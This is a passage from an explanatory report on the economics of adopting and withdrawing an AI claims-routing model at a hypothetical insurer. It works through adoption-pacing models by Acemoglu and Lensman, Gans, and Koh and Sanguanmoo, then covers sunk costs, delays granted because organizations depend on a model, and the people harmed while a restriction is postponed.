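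The model treats the chance of being unable to switch back as fixed, but an organization can influence it. Halving it would halve the expected loss and justify adopting sooner. An organization that keeps a share of the work manual or has a tested exit plan may therefore have reason to adopt earlier than its competitors.

Firms in the model adopt too fast because they ignore part of the damage, just as the insurer ignores the harm to claimants. They may also adopt in the wrong order, starting with profitable but harmful uses. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct both problems. If officials can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait, a policy Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

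The insurer can use the same idea to do better than full withdrawal. Suppose the $300 average harm covers two kinds of claim. In the 10% that involve injured people who can't work, an error costs the claimant $2,100, and in the rest it costs $100. Returning only the injury claims to clerks costs the insurer $4,700 a month and spares claimants 20 errors, which would have cost them $42,000. Even if hiring two clerks and reworking all five systems cost $216,000, the change would pay off in under six months. The model is still the better choice for the other claims, because the harm per error is below the break-even point of $235.

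### Gans on learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn of harm. In this two-period model, harm can come to light only if people use the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of adoption, so full adoption reveals whether it is harmful.

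When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from use favors adopting quickly. Given its figures, the insurer should try the model even if the chance of the $400 harm were as high as 69%. Between 53% and 69%, it would expect a loss in the first year, but what it learned would be worth more than that loss.

When adoption is irreversible, how much use to allow depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted fully should hold back somewhat to avoid being stuck, while a pessimist who would otherwise have refused may do better to allow a little use to learn from it. The table compares the insurer's choices under the two assumptions about learning, again with equal chances of a $50 and a $400 harm.

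| Expected net gain over two years | Harm becomes known with time | Harm becomes known only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now, removal free | $246,000 | $246,000 |
| Adopt fully now, removal impossible | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $222,000 | $24,000 |

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because they assume that waiting provides information and that some users will be unable to go back. If waiting provides no information, their argument for delay no longer holds. But when removal is impossible, partial adoption is still better than full adoption. Applied to these figures, Gans's equation for expected welfare gives the highest result, an expected gain of $86,000, when the insurer uses the model for about 56% of claims in the first year.

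A small trial may reveal more than Gans assumes. At 10% of claims, the model would misroute about 40 a month, enough for the insurer to find out within a year whether an error costs $50 or $400. If the trial does reveal this, its expected gain is about $205,000, even if the insurer could never take the model off those claims. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments of this kind instead of a general pause.

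The right assumption about learning depends on the kind of harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble real use, as with building materials, and less well when people change their behavior in response. The insurer can measure the error rate on old claims without putting the model to use, but it can't learn that way whether reviewers will stop reading or which teams will start relying on the output. A small trial may also miss some of those effects, since a staffing office has little reason to plan shifts around a model that sorts one claim in ten.

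Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They assume that a firm can't scale a technology back, may know more about it than the regulator, and may ignore some of the harm. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a limit on how far the firm may expand by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The firm can expand more slowly than the limit allows, and the regulator doesn't push it to go faster because the firm may have private reasons for caution.

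They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, such a limit is the only kind the regulator will always want to carry out. If a regulator lets the insurer adopt freely and threatens a ban in month 24, the ban will by then cost $596,000 more than it would have in month 1. If the harm is $300, the regulator will no longer want to impose it. An insurer that foresees this may have a reason to let its clerks go sooner.

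### Sunk costs and lost income

A *sunk cost* is money already spent that no later decision can recover. If the insurer spent $250,000 installing its model, that money is gone whether or not it keeps the model, so it should not count against withdrawal. The $596,000 does count, because the insurer pays it only if it withdraws the model. Managers may resist a withdrawal that would make the $250,000 look wasted, but avoiding that embarrassment benefits them, not the insurer.

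The same reasoning can favor completing a withdrawal. Suppose the insurer has already spent $400,000 of the $596,000 when a new manager proposes keeping the model. Finishing the withdrawal now costs only the remaining $196,000. At a harm of $300, the insurer would recover that amount in about 15 months, instead of 46 for the full cost, so a withdrawal that was hard to justify at the start may be well worth finishing.

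Suppliers may overstate the cost of a restriction by counting all their lost income. The insurer's supplier would lose $5,000 a month in fees, but the insurer would stop paying those fees, and the $47,000 estimate of the insurer's lost savings already subtracts them. If each claim costs the supplier $0.30, the supplier would also avoid $3,000 of expenses, so only its lost profit of $2,000 is an additional loss.

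Such losses can still decide the outcome politically. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a technology usually benefits identifiable people immediately, while its harm is delayed and spread over many. The insurer knows it would lose $47,000 a month. The 200 claimants affected each month don't know one another, and many don't know that a model misrouted their claim. The article adds that those who want controls often lose at first but do better as the harm grows and the technology for reducing it improves. Car makers, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them cut emissions. Late controls are enough only if the harm done in the meantime is reversible.

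### Delays granted because of dependence

Dependence was a stated reason for postponing or softening action in some of the cases described earlier. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025 partly because users depended on it. Dependence was also why some federal agencies got six months to stop using Claude and why researchers could not run Epic's two sepsis models silently.

In the first two cases, dependence delayed the model's removal but did not prevent it, and neither removal was a response to the model's error rate. The sepsis study is closer to the problem of known unreliability because dependence interfered with measuring errors. None of the three shows how long officials would tolerate a dangerous component because organizations relied on it.

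A regulator asked for such a delay should ask for the figures behind it. The insurer could show how many clerks it needs, which five systems need rework, and how much of the cost it would avoid with six months' notice. An organization that can only say the model is essential may not have worked out these figures. It may also be exaggerating, as Legion probably did when it called the loss of a three-day-old model existential.

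### When the cost reflects a good model

A component can be expensive to remove simply because it is useful. About two-thirds of the insurer's $1,724,000 is lost savings, which measure how much cheaper the model is than clerks. The other third is the one-time cost of undoing two years of adaptation. To separate the two, the insurer can ask whether it would adopt the model today if it still had its clerks and its old systems. If it would, a high removal cost is not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

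The lost savings can also grow because the fallback has got worse, though, as happened with the clerks in the drill, who had become slower and less accurate. An organization that cites a component's growing value should check whether the component has improved or the fallback has declined.

### Waiting for a better model

Switching to a newer model may cost less than withdrawal. Suppose a supplier releases a model that costs the same, misroutes only 2% of claims, and would be acceptable to the regulator. Switching costs the insurer $72,000. The new model prevents 200 errors a month, which saves the insurer $8,000 and, at $300 of harm per error, saves claimants $60,000. Counting both savings, the switch pays off in just over a month.

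In month 24, an insurer that confidently expects such a model within a year should therefore not rehire twelve clerks in the meantime. But it needs good grounds for that expectation, which it could easily renew every year. While the insurer waits, claimants keep losing $60,000 a month, and more systems may come to depend on the current model. The insurer could set a date for restricting the current model if no better one has passed its tests, and pay claimants for the errors until then.

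### The victims of delay

Postponing a restriction leaves people exposed to a known harm. Earlier controls on American coal-fired power plants, for example, would have saved more lives. Tighter controls helped cut estimated deaths from respiratory illness caused by the plants from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

But when one technology is restricted, people use another in its place, which may be worse. The article compares those coal deaths with the toll of the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl, which killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to cause 4,000 early deaths from cancer. American coal plants killed more people in 2010 than three such accidents would. A government that blocked nuclear power out of caution and burned coal instead could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

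Switching off an unreliable sepsis alert can also harm patients if doctors would miss more cases without it. Whether the 183 useful warnings at Michigan outweighed the thousands of false alarms depends on how many of those 183 patients would have benefited and how much care the false alarms would have taken from other patients. A hospital needs both figures to know whether switching the alert off now or waiting would harm more people.
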